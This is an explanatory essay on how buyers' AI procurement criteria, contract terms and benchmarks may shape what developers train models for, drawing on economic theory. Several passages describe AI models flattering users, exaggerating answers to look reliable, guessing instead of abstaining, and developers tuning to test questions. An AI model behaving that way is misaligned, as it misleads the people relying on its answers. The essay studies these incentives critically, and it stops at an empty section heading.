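# How buyers' procurement criteria affect what AI developers optimize

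## How AI is bought, and how a purchase can reach a model's training

Procurement is the process by which an organization chooses and pays for goods and services from outside suppliers. Companies, hospitals and governments now buy artificial intelligence this way, mostly as large language models (programs that learn from text to write and answer questions) or as products that run on such models. The qualities a buyer uses to compare offers, such as price, security or accuracy, are its procurement criteria. These criteria may shape the models, because the companies that train them, the developers, need the buyers' money. If buyers pay for speed and agreeable answers and never check whether the answers are true, developers may come to train for speed and agreeableness. But buyers may care a good deal about accuracy, their criteria may never reach the people who train models, and pleasing buyers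 may not make a model less honest.

### One purchase, from need to renewal

Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to spend less time typing. (Ontario has run a public tender for AI note-taking tools for this purpose.) The hospital starts by writing a statement of need. *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), a cheat sheet from Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing, recommends stating an outcome, such as "Reduce documentation time by 40%", instead of a feature such as voice transcription. This is sensible because vendors may know better ways to save time than the hospital does, but the 40% target doesn't require the notes to be accurate.

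The hospital then publishes a request for proposals (RFP), which states its requirements and how it will score offers. Some requirements are mandatory, so the hospital rejects an offer that doesn't encrypt patient records, for example, without scoring it. Each remaining criterion has a weight, which is the share of the total score it can earn. Suppose the weights are 40 for price, 30 for ease of use, 20 for security and 10 for accuracy. Two vendors each earn 80% of the marks for price and security, or 48 points. Vendor A earns 90% for ease of use and 50% for accuracy, for a total of 80. Vendor B earns 70% for ease of use and 90% for accuracy, for a total of 78, so the hospital buys Vendor A's tool even though it is less accurate. If the hospital had set a minimum threshold of 60% for accuracy, it would have rejected Vendor A's offer and bought Vendor B's tool.

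Real scoring works much like this but involves more people. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how they buy AI. In one city, ten evaluators each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration.

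A buyer that weights accuracy heavily still has to define it. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns that non-experts confuse accuracy with precision, and that precision can trade off against recall. For a note-taking tool, precision is the share of statements in the note that match what the doctor and patient said, and recall is the share of the important things they said that appear in the note. A tool that records only the clearest remarks gains precision but loses recall. If a hospital asks only for "accuracy", each vendor can report whichever measure makes its tool look better.

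The hospital next runs a pilot, a paid trial on its own wards, and then signs a contract that sets the price, the term and who pays when something goes wrong. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, by contrast, had to sign before they could use a system behind the vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms only after harms had surfaced. Renewal lets the buyer apply its criteria again, this time with experience of the product. The Open Contracting Partnership therefore prefers a short first term, with renewal conditional on performance, to a fixed term of 60 months, under which a vendor has little to lose from performing badly in the first year.

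Buyers acquire much of their AI without going through these steps. Johnson and colleagues found that the seven cities they studied acquired most of theirs without a competitive solicitation. The cities used purchasing cards for AI below a cost threshold, accepted free tools or donations, or "piggybacked" on another government's contract. Vendors also added AI features to software the cities already owned, sometimes with no way to decline them. The British government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* also cover suppliers who use AI to meet a requirement that didn't mention it. The study can't support a national percentage because its seven cities were mostly large and found through professional contacts, but it suggests that the weights in published tenders are not a reliable record of how organizations in general choose AI.

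### Between the buyer and the developer

The hospital will probably deal with an application vendor or a reseller rather than a developer. An application vendor sells a product that runs on a model, often one trained by another company. A reseller passes on someone else's product and may add little to it. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched public documents for business relationships around 36 model providers and found about 9,700 organizations, including chipmakers, cloud companies, investors, application builders and customers. One firm often has several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs a chatbot.

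*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer supplies a general model and the computing power for fine-tuning (further training on specialized data), while the downstream firm supplies the data and expertise. For example, legal-software companies have fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data.

The middleman can deal with a buyer's criterion itself, without passing it on to the developer. If the doctors complain that the notes are too long, the application vendor can rewrite the standing instructions it sends to the model, add a checking step, fine-tune its own version or move to a rival's model. Only in the last case does the developer lose a customer, and even then it may learn nothing about the doctors. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, notes in *Increasing Public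 Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) that agencies commonly get language models through resellers and other intermediaries, and that changes to the product then depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A single city has less bargaining power than the federal government, and Johnson and colleagues heard many accounts of vendors that refused to amend terms or supply basic information. But an application vendor that serves several hundred hospitals can pass on the complaints they share, and has more influence with a developer than any one hospital.

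### How developers train a model after pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. This makes it fluent, though not yet much good as an assistant. To improve it, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the preference model, on these choices. It gives every answer a score, and in the standard version the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person will prefer one answer to the other:

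P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training process adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training objective is the score that the training process adjusts a model to raise.

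The preference model predicts which answer people will choose, and they can choose badly. If the raters cannot spot an invented court case, the preference model cannot learn from their choices to penalize it. Developers therefore also use other objectives, such as whether a program passes its tests or how another model judges an answer against written principles.

Finally, the developer runs internal tests on several candidate models and decides which to release. A buyer's criterion can enter through the instructions to raters, the choice of practice tasks, an internal test, or the choice between finished candidates. A developer that repeatedly releases the candidate customers like best is optimizing for customer preference, even if no training objective includes it.

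### Sycophancy, hallucination, abstention and refusal

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, a manager asks whether a sales forecast that assumes impossible growth looks sound, and the model praises it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the idea in AI research to training on human feedback, in which models learn to optimize for approval and not necessarily for truth. They also reasonably object that researchers measure sycophancy in at least five ways. Some ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and count how often the model changes it, while others give the user an invented biography and check whether the answers shift to suit it. Sycophancy rates from different methods are not comparable, and none of the methods they reviewed measured whether people perceived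 the behavior as sycophantic.

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, as when a note-taking tool records a dose that nobody mentioned. One participant in the interviews by Johnson and colleagues recalled a chatbot purchase in which such errors were "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. In abstention, a model responds that it does not know instead of guessing, as when a paralegal asks for a precedent and the model replies that it can find none. In a refusal, a model declines to do what a user asked, such as write a fake phishing email that a bank's security team requested for staff training.

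Refusal is mainly a matter of safety, and the other three are mainly matters of honesty. Honesty concerns whether a model's statements are true as far as it can tell, and whether it admits uncertainty. Safety concerns whether the model causes harm or helps someone else cause it. A model can have either quality without the other. One that correctly explains how to make a poison is honest but unsafe, and one that refuses every dangerous request may still invent invoice numbers. Security, which buyers more often write down as a criterion, is different from both. It usually means protecting data from theft and misuse, so a secure tool can still fill a patient's record with errors.

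### Five routes from a purchase to training

The most obvious way a purchase can influence a model's training is through revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, an analyst firm's note from before the public filing, put enterprise clients at about 80% of revenue at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from the share prospectus that the company has committed billions to computing while its customers can leave at any time. This gives a developer a strong reason to study lost deals. But a customer may leave because of the price, the speed or the false answers, and the developer cannot tell which from the lost revenue unless somebody asks.

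Customers' own test sets contain far more detail. A business may collect a few hundred real questions, write down the answers it wants and test each new model against them. OpenAI invites customers to share these evaluations and uses them to measure model quality and inform future evaluation and training, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. In return, it processes up to seven evaluation runs a week for free and gives some organizations free daily usage on the traffic they share. Sharing is off by default.

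Developers can also learn from what users type and how they rate the replies, but current terms prevent most of this for business customers. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company does not train by default on data from its business products or from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar it from training on customer content, including what a customer's own users submit. So if the hospital's application vendor uses Claude under these terms, Anthropic may not train on the doctors' notes.

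Both companies make exceptions to their rule against training on business customers' data. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a business user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, although the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the buttons. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can also opt into a partner program that permits training on its data. The ratings measure whether users liked the tool, and they come only from users who chose to click. Consumers, by contrast, have a setting that lets Anthropic use their chats to improve Claude. Developers sell largely the same models to businesses and consumers, so a hospital may buy a model partly shaped by consumers' tastes. Staff can also bypass the business exclusion by using free tools at work. One city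 official told Johnson and colleagues about an employee's free transcription tool whose vendor could use the city's data to improve its models.

In Anthropic's terms, the exclusion covers only inputs and outputs. A separate clause lets the company use any feedback a customer chooses to give about the service. A customer who complains to an account manager that the model refuses too often can therefore influence the next model, even if none of the customer's documents enter the training data.

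Contract terms could also, in principle, affect training. Standard terms favor the seller. Anthropic, for example, provides its services "as is", does not warrant that outputs are accurate, and makes the customer responsible for checking them. A large enough buyer can ask for more. OMB tells federal agencies to include requirements on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in new contracts for language models. A developer might meet such requirements by changing its training, but it might also meet them by adding a line to the model's standing instructions or improving its documentation.

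That leaves public benchmarks, which are standard tests whose scores buyers can look up. OMB has agencies request the developer's summary documents on a model, which often report benchmark scores. Tomei, Jain and Franklin observe in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all adopted the same well-known tests of knowledge and mathematics. No middleman is necessary here, because the developer can see the test and knows that buyers will see the result. However, the cities in Johnson and colleagues' interviews had no common benchmark for most public-sector tasks. Vendors reported results on their own private data, and one privacy specialist did not know how to tell whether a reported figure was good.

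### Three links that must all hold

The worry about procurement rests on three claims: buyers reward some quality X, developers train for X, and training for X makes models less honest or less safe. All three must be true, so someone who gives each a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole chain only about 34%. The effect also depends on what X is, since the same mechanism should make models more honest if buyers reward accuracy and check for it. Tomei and colleagues similarly argue that the standards of very large buyers, such as the US military, shape what suppliers make, and that AI procurement could do the same for safety.

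Evidence that buyers reward a particular quality can come from the weights and thresholds in RFPs, surveys of purchasers, and records of what organizations pay for and renew. Spending is better evidence than survey answers, because buyers can easily tell a surveyor that accuracy comes first and then choose a product for other reasons. Even a published weight may mislead if every vendor scored the same on that criterion and the buyer chose on price.

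The claim that developers train for a particular quality is harder to test from outside, because training objectives are mostly trade secrets. Developers sometimes describe them, usually after a problem, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its April 2025 GPT-4o update because it flattered users. In other industries, researchers have been able to compare products before and after a large buyer changed its criteria. A trend in AI models is weak evidence that buyers influenced training, because models have become faster and more capable for many reasons, and a developer might have pursued both qualities even if no hospital or city had asked for them.

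Experiments can test whether training a model for a particular objective does harm. A researcher can train copies of one model on different objectives, such as user approval and verified accuracy, and compare how often each copy misleads people or assists with something dangerous. Experiments on users can test whether people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them than to correct answers. Such work can establish cause and effect under the conditions of the experiment, but finding out whether any developer trains on a similar objective because its customers reward it requires evidence about developers.

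## Economic theory: what sellers supply when buyers score some qualities and not others

Since the early 1990s, economists have modeled what happens when a buyer wants several qualities from a seller but can measure or reward only some of them. They take the buyer's rewards as given and work out what a profit-seeking seller would do, so the models are mostly relevant to the claim that developers train for whatever buyers pay for. The models can't establish that any AI developer behaves this way, but they identify the conditions under which honesty would suffer.

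### Paying for the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the exam. The opponents thought a fixed salary would do less damage. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina had given her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A developer that trained a model on the questions in a buyer's test would be doing much the same thing.

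In the model, a principal (the person who pays) hires an agent (the person who works). The agent divides effort among several tasks, at a personal cost that depends on the whole mix. The principal sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a fixed sum plus a commission on each signal. Suppose there are two tasks, and the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best commission on task 1 is then

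α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task, r is the agent's risk aversion, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for the agent's effort, and a commission on test scores draws effort away from creative thinking. The principal should then set a lower commission, which in extreme cases is negative. If C₁₂ is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, and a larger commission on the measured task increases effort on both.

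Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether he pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead the contractor to put all his effort into finishing on time. This result holds only if effort is fully interchangeable between the two tasks and the contractor does some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom justify the second condition by assuming that people enjoy working up to a point.

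AI developers probably meet the second requirement, since they have reputations to protect and employees who care whether the product misleads people. They meet the first only in part, because although engineers and computing time can move from one goal to another, a single improvement in training may serve both. A fixed salary is harder to copy, because a vendor earns nothing from a tender unless it wins, so every scored criterion is a strong incentive. The nearest equivalent may be to set a minimum for a measurable quality and award no points for exceeding it. A hospital could require each note within 30 seconds and give no extra credit for 10 seconds, so that vendors gain nothing by sacrificing accuracy for more speed.

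### A worked example with efficiency and honesty

Suppose a seller chooses a level of efficiency, q₁, and a level of honesty, q₂, neither of them below zero, to maximize

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ − (q₁² + q₂²)/2 − g·q₁q₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ are what buyers pay for each quality. The squared terms make each further improvement more expensive than the last. The term g plays the same role as C₁₂ above. When g is positive, effort spent on either efficiency or honesty makes the other more expensive to improve, and when g is negative, it makes the other cheaper to improve.

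The seller improves each quality until a little more of it costs as much as it earns, which gives two equations:

w₁ = q₁ + g·q₂ and w₂ = q₂ + g·q₁

Solving them for honesty gives

q₂ = (w₂ − g·w₁) / (1 − g²)

for any g between −1 and 1. If the result is negative, the seller supplies no honesty. The units are arbitrary, and zero means no effort beyond whatever honesty the model has anyway, not a model that always lies. The table gives the honesty supplied for two sets of weights and three values of g.

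| Weights (efficiency, honesty) | Compete (g = 0.5) | Independent (g = 0) | Support each other (g = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

When the two qualities compete (g = 0.5), quadrupling the weight on honesty raises honesty only from 0 to about 0.13. Keeping the weights at 0.9 and 0.1 but changing g to −0.5 raises it to about 0.73. The sign of g therefore matters as much as the weights, and a buyer who ignores honesty may still get a good deal of it if honesty and efficiency improve together.

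The example also has a threshold, because the seller supplies honesty only if w₂ is greater than g·w₁. If g is 0.5 and the weights add up to 1, honesty needs a weight of more than one third. Buyers who raise its weight from 5% to 30% would see no change, and might wrongly conclude that developers ignore procurement criteria.

The sign of g for real models is unclear. It may be positive, because a model that abstains when unsure completes fewer tasks, and the staff who work on honesty could be working on speed. But it may be negative, because a model that can tell when it is wrong can correct itself before it answers, and users waste less time on its mistakes. The sign may also differ between kinds of honesty. Accurate note-taking probably saves doctors time, while telling a manager that his forecast is unrealistic may lower the vendor's rating.

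### Scoring auctions

Economists call a weighted tender like the hospital's a scoring auction. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) models government purchases in which firms offer a price and a quality, and the buyer ranks the offers by a scoring rule. In the simplest version, a firm's score is s·q − p, where q is quality, p is price and s is the weight on quality.

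Suppose a buyer scores each bid as S = s·q − p, where q is quality, s is the weight on quality and p is price, and suppose quality costs the firm q²/2 to produce. To reach a given score S, the firm must charge p = s·q − S, so its profit is s·q − S − q²/2. This is greatest when q = s, whatever S is. Tougher competition forces the firm to offer a higher score, which it does entirely by cutting its price while keeping quality at s. More bidders may bring in a firm that can produce quality more cheaply, but they don't lead any particular firm to improve a quality that earns no points.

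Che found that a buyer who can commit to a scoring rule does best with one that rewards quality less than the buyer values it. A firm that can produce quality cheaply keeps part of its cost advantage over rivals as profit. That advantage grows with the quality the buyer asks for, so the buyer accepts somewhat lower quality to pay less. A low weight on accuracy in a published tender may therefore come from a buyer who cares a great deal about accuracy and is bargaining for a lower price.

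Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, showed that in theory scoring auctions beat several other common procedures, including auctions on price alone with minimum quality thresholds. This is compatible with the advice to replace points for speed with a threshold, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Asker and Cantillon (2010) explicitly assume that quality is contractible, meaning that the buyer can write it into the contract and enforce it. Their example is highway repair, where a state can count the days until the road reopens. If every quality that matters is contractible, points are better than thresholds because each supplier can find its cheapest mix of qualities. But if honesty isn't contractible, points for speed may lead suppliers to sacrifice honesty for speed.

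AI purchasing also departs from these models because a developer trains one model and sells it to thousands of buyers, whereas a highway contractor can plan each job around a state's scoring rule. An application vendor can adapt its product to a tender, but the developer responds, if at all, to something like the average of its customers' weights. In the worked example with g at 0.5, suppose some buyers use weights of 0.9 and 0.1, with the second on honesty, and more careful buyers use 0.6 and 0.4. The more careful buyers must supply more than about 78% of revenue before the average weight on honesty passes one third, and below that share they get the same model as everyone else.

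### When the contract cannot specify quality

Quality can fall after the buyer has signed the contract. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a private contractor. The person running the prison can put effort into cutting costs, which lowers quality somewhat, or into improving quality. The contract is too vague to forbid cuts such as hiring lower-paid guards. Both sides can observe the loss of quality, but neither can prove it to a court.

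The contractor then makes some cost cuts that do more harm than good and passes up some improvements worth making. Suppose a vendor of note-taking software could move the hospital to a smaller, cheaper model. Switching would cost the vendor $50,000 in staff time and save it $100,000 in computing, but the hospital's doctors would lose $80,000 worth of time correcting worse notes. The vendor gains $50,000, so it makes the switch, even though the two sides together lose $30,000. Now suppose the vendor could spend $60,000 developing a checking step worth $100,000 to the hospital. The contract doesn't mention it, so the vendor must negotiate a payment once the work is done. In the economic model, the two sides split the $100,000 equally, so the vendor expects $50,000, which is less than its cost, and doesn't do the work.

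In the model, cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) and reduces quality by b(e), while improvement effort i adds β(i). The best outcome for both sides together requires c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1. The contractor instead sets c′(e) = 1 and β′(i)/2 = 1, so it cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. A government employee needs permission to cut costs and so takes the lost quality into account, but has weaker incentives to do either kind of work. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is always cheaper, while its quality may be higher or lower. Their case for public provision is strongest when cost cutting seriously damages quality and innovation offers little gain.

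A hospital can't train its own frontier model, but it can imitate public provision in one respect by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers. Nobody can then replace the model without the hospital's approval, but the hospital gives up the vendor's improvements.

The model also assumes that the buyer and the contractor can deal only with each other, whereas many business customers of AI can leave a developer at any time. Hart and colleagues argue that if consumers can judge quality for themselves and choose among competing suppliers, a supplier that cuts quality has to accept a lower price, which gives it exactly the right incentives. They thought consumers could judge most goods well enough, perhaps schools too, but probably not health care. How far this argument applies to AI depends largely on whether buyers can judge honesty.

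### Why honesty is hard to check even after use

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after they have used it. Car repairs are the usual example, because a driver whose car now runs doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Much of a model's honesty is also hard to judge, because people ask it questions they don't know the answers to, and checking its answers takes some of the time it was supposed to save. A doctor who reads an AI-written note in the evening may notice a wrong dose, but nothing in the note shows that a symptom was left out.

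Serious falsehoods may also be too rare for a small check to find. If a hospital reviews 100 notes and finds no invented statements, the true rate could still be 3%, since a tool with that rate would pass such a review about one time in twenty. At 1,000 notes a day, that would mean 30 notes with invented statements. Other errors appear too late to affect a purchase. An audit may uncover a mistake in tax advice several years after the firm has renewed its contract, when nobody can tell whether the software or the accountant was to blame.

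A buyer can verify every fact in a tool's answers without verifying that the tool is honest. Two tools may make the same number of errors, but one marks the doubtful lines and the other presents everything with equal confidence. The buyer sees the answers but not the model's internal estimate of whether they are right, so the buyer can't easily tell a guess from an honest mistake. The prison model doesn't cover this problem, because in that model the government can observe the decline in quality.

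A buyer can still pay someone to check a large sample of answers against the truth and count errors and abstentions separately. The buyer can then score part of honesty, though a badly designed score can make things worse.

### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a student's score but never lower it. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under any such right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. Nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank an abstention below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

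A hospital's or law firm's pilot can have the same flaw. Suppose it tests two vendors' models on 100 questions. Each model reliably answers 70 correctly, and on the other 30 a guess has a 20% chance of being right. Vendor A's model abstains on all 30 and scores 70. Vendor B's model guesses, gets 6 more right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. A buyer that counts only correct answers chooses Vendor B, even though its model can reliably answer no more questions than Vendor A's and has given the buyer's staff 24 false answers.

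A penalty for wrong answers corrects this. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)·k points from giving it. This is more than zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If the buyer wants answers only when the model is more than t confident, it should set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

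k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, Vendor A still scores 70 and Vendor B falls to 76 − 72 = 4. The two vendors tie when the penalty is 0.25, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the same as the chance that each of Vendor B's guesses is right.

Kalai and colleagues would like the penalty to reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical for public benchmarks because the harm varies with the application and the user. It is more practical for an individual buyer. If a correct answer saves a paralegal 10 minutes and a false one takes 90 minutes to discover and repair, the penalty should be 9 and the confidence threshold 90%. The buyer should also state the threshold in the instructions to the model, as Kalai and colleagues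 propose for benchmarks. Otherwise the test may favor whichever vendor happened to tune its model to a similar level of caution.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining produces false statements even from error-free text, so bad scoring doesn't explain every hallucination. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for example, they expect the pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Scoring matters in the later stages of training, when developers could teach a model to abstain. Leaderboards plausibly make developers reluctant to do so, but the paper argues for this from the way benchmarks grade answers and doesn't measure it. The framework also suits single factual questions better than open-ended work such as summaries, which can contain one small error or ten serious ones.

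The same change in scoring may show the sign of g. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes models worse at judging their own confidence and more likely to hallucinate on other kinds of problem. They had models state a confidence with each answer, and added to the reward a Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if given with 90% confidence and 0.04 if given with 20%, so a model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Accuracy and calibration (how well stated confidence matches actual results) improved together, so g need not be positive for this kind of honesty. The result doesn't carry over to sycophancy, where the honest answer may be the one that users dislike.

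### Competition among imperfect sellers

So far the seller has mostly faced a fixed set of rewards. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether rivalry between several AI providers can protect a user when none of the providers fully shares her goals. They represent the goals of the user and of each provider by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Their condition, market alignment, is that some weighted combination of the providers' utility functions comes within a small distance ε of the user's:

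|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. The weights can't be negative, and c is any constant.

In one example, a doctor consults AI tools sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants the patient to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. If every treatment uses exactly one company's drug, the companies' preferences for their own drugs add the same amount to their average utility whichever drug the doctor prescribes. That average is therefore the patient's health plus a constant, so it matches the doctor's goal even though no single company's utility does.

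One result closely resembles a procurement. Each provider fixes how its model will behave, and the user evaluates all the models and signs with the provider whose model serves her best. In equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its model alone, her utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her. If she did worse than with the aligned model, any provider could win her business by offering that model. Since none does, each provider must do at least as well under the current outcome. The weighted combination of their utilities must then be at least as high too, and because this combination is close to the user's own utility, she can't be doing much worse than with the aligned model.

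The paper's experiments mainly test the condition. Collina and colleagues made 100 variants of a prompt, had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios with each, and compared the ratings with those from the original prompt. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single variant. For movie ratings by real people, it reduced error by more than 70%. But a simple average did poorly, and for movies it was worse than the best single variant. In small simulated markets, the user usually gained substantially when a second provider entered. These results make the condition credible when providers' errors differ, but using many varied prompts largely guaranteed that they would.

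Competition cancels the biases on which sellers differ, but real developers may have errors in common. If every provider earns more when users spend longer with its tool, every weighted combination contains the same preference for longer use, and adding another provider doesn't remove it. A bias toward agreeable answers could also be shared if developers all learn from similar human ratings or all sell to buyers with similar scoring rules.

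The paper's user can also calculate exactly how much each model would benefit her across all the situations she will meet, and she uses the model she picks perfectly. A hospital has only a few weeks of pilot data and a survey of its doctors. If the doctors give higher ratings to notes that agree with their first impressions, competition will push vendors to produce such notes, and adding vendors will increase that pressure. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users act optimally, sellers find the equilibrium of a very complex game, and all users share the same goals. Their assumption that providers commit in advance is more realistic, since a developer trains a model before most of its customers try it.

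### Users who check mainly surprising answers

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes how sycophancy could benefit a company even if nobody rewards agreement. The company advertises its model by what it does best, such as graduate-level mathematics. A user with a legal question doesn't know whether the model is equally reliable in law, and judges this partly from its answers. The company wants the model to look as reliable in law as in mathematics, so it decides before any questions arrive how the model will turn its estimates into answers.

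An honest model's estimate is a compromise between what the user expected and what the model's evidence indicates. The more reliable the evidence, the more weight it gets. A highly reliable model therefore gives answers further from what the user expected, and a less reliable one can look better by exaggerating. In the paper's main numerical example, an honest model puts a weight of 0.97 on its evidence where it is as good as advertised, but only 0.3 in the user's field. Suppose a manager expects sales to grow by 5%, and the model's honest estimate is 15%. If the manager never checks the model's answers, the company's best policy is to multiply the 10-point difference by about 1.8, so the model reports growth of 23%. If he checks a quarter of all answers at random, the factor falls to 1.19 and the reported growth to about 17%. Even if he checks every answer, the factor is still about 1.06.

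The direction can change if the manager checks surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check tends to reveal that the model is less accurate than advertised, so the company gains from answers close to what the manager already believed, which are less likely to be checked. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if the chance of a check rises steeply enough as answers become more surprising, every optimal policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. They also computed a case with the same reliabilities where that chance rises from zero for an expected answer to nearly a quarter for a surprising one. The optimal policy moved about 85% of the model's estimates toward the user's view and exaggerated the rest.

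No pattern of checking in this model makes complete honesty the best policy, and Cheng and Reshidi correctly conclude that more checking is not a cure. But the pattern of checking seems to matter a great deal, since a random check of every answer leaves only a 6% exaggeration in their results. When doctors double-check only what surprises them, they reward agreement. A hospital that audits a random sample of notes removes that reward.

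Some of the assumptions fit AI purchasing well. Companies advertise benchmark results from fields other than the buyer's, and they set a model's habits in training. It is less realistic to assume that the user knows the company's reporting policy and that the company cares only about looking as reliable as advertised. The model must also have information about what the user expects, which it has when he states his opinion in the question but not when he only asks for a figure. The incentive to flatter users comes from uncertainty about the model's reliability in their field, so a buyer that measures this reliability in a pilot and tells its staff the result should weaken that incentive.

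The theory also predicts that sycophancy fades on topics where the model is nearly as reliable as advertised, and on topics where it knows almost nothing, because on the latter it has to exaggerate to look informed. This could distinguish the theory from the usual explanation, that human raters generally prefer agreement, which gives no obvious reason for sycophancy to fade where the model knows least.

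### Insurers, auditors and investors

A buyer that can't judge honesty or safety may be able to rely on someone else who can. Tomei and colleagues argue that insurers, auditors and investors, as well as buyers, can make safer AI more profitable. They start from a formula for the value of an AI investment to a company that dislikes risk:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Suppose a company values a product at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, and λ is the company's aversion to risk. One note-taking tool has an expected return of $1 million with a standard deviation of $600,000, and a more dependable tool has an expected return of $900,000 with a standard deviation of $200,000. A hospital with a λ of 0.5 values the first at $700,000 and the second at $800,000, so it buys the dependable one. If excitement about AI lowers λ to 0.1,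 the values become $940,000 and $880,000, and the hospital buys the riskier tool. Tomei and colleagues suggest that companies underestimate risk this way during periods of hype.

Insurance would put a price on the risk. Owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, for example, installed new roofs after their premiums rose. Insurers against cyberattacks charge less to companies with good defenses and turn away those with poor ones. Audits can have a similar effect. When Zoom came under scrutiny for weak encryption during the pandemic, it hired outside security firms and improved its encryption. In the prison model's terms, a premium that rises when quality falls makes the vendor pay for part of the damage caused by its cost cutting, even if its contract with the buyer doesn't mention that damage.

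An inspector can see a new roof and a security firm can test encryption, but an AI's honesty is often harder to check. Tomei and colleagues make standardized disclosure a condition of the approach, because insurers and buyers can't price a risk that each developer describes in its own way. They also list serious obstacles to insuring AI: models are opaque, liability law is unsettled, and many companies use the same few underlying models. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

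Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society. One reason is that E(X) in their formula includes only the company's own returns, unless someone explicitly adds harm to outsiders. If an error in a note injures a patient, the hospital takes this into account to the extent that it expects to pay compensation or lose its reputation. Harm from sycophancy may not be counted even to that extent. A manager who receives flattering advice for a year and makes slightly worse decisions has no obvious claim to file, so his insurer has no loss from which to set a premium.

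## Studies of tenders and vendor disclosures: what public buyers score

Public tenders contain real examples of the scoring rules that economic models take as given. In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, described how the province had scored AI scribes, which are tools that take medical notes. Her report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), gives the points for every criterion, the pass mark and the test results. Most of the evidence about other public buyers comes from interviews and from forms in which vendors describe their own products.

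### How Ontario scored AI scribes

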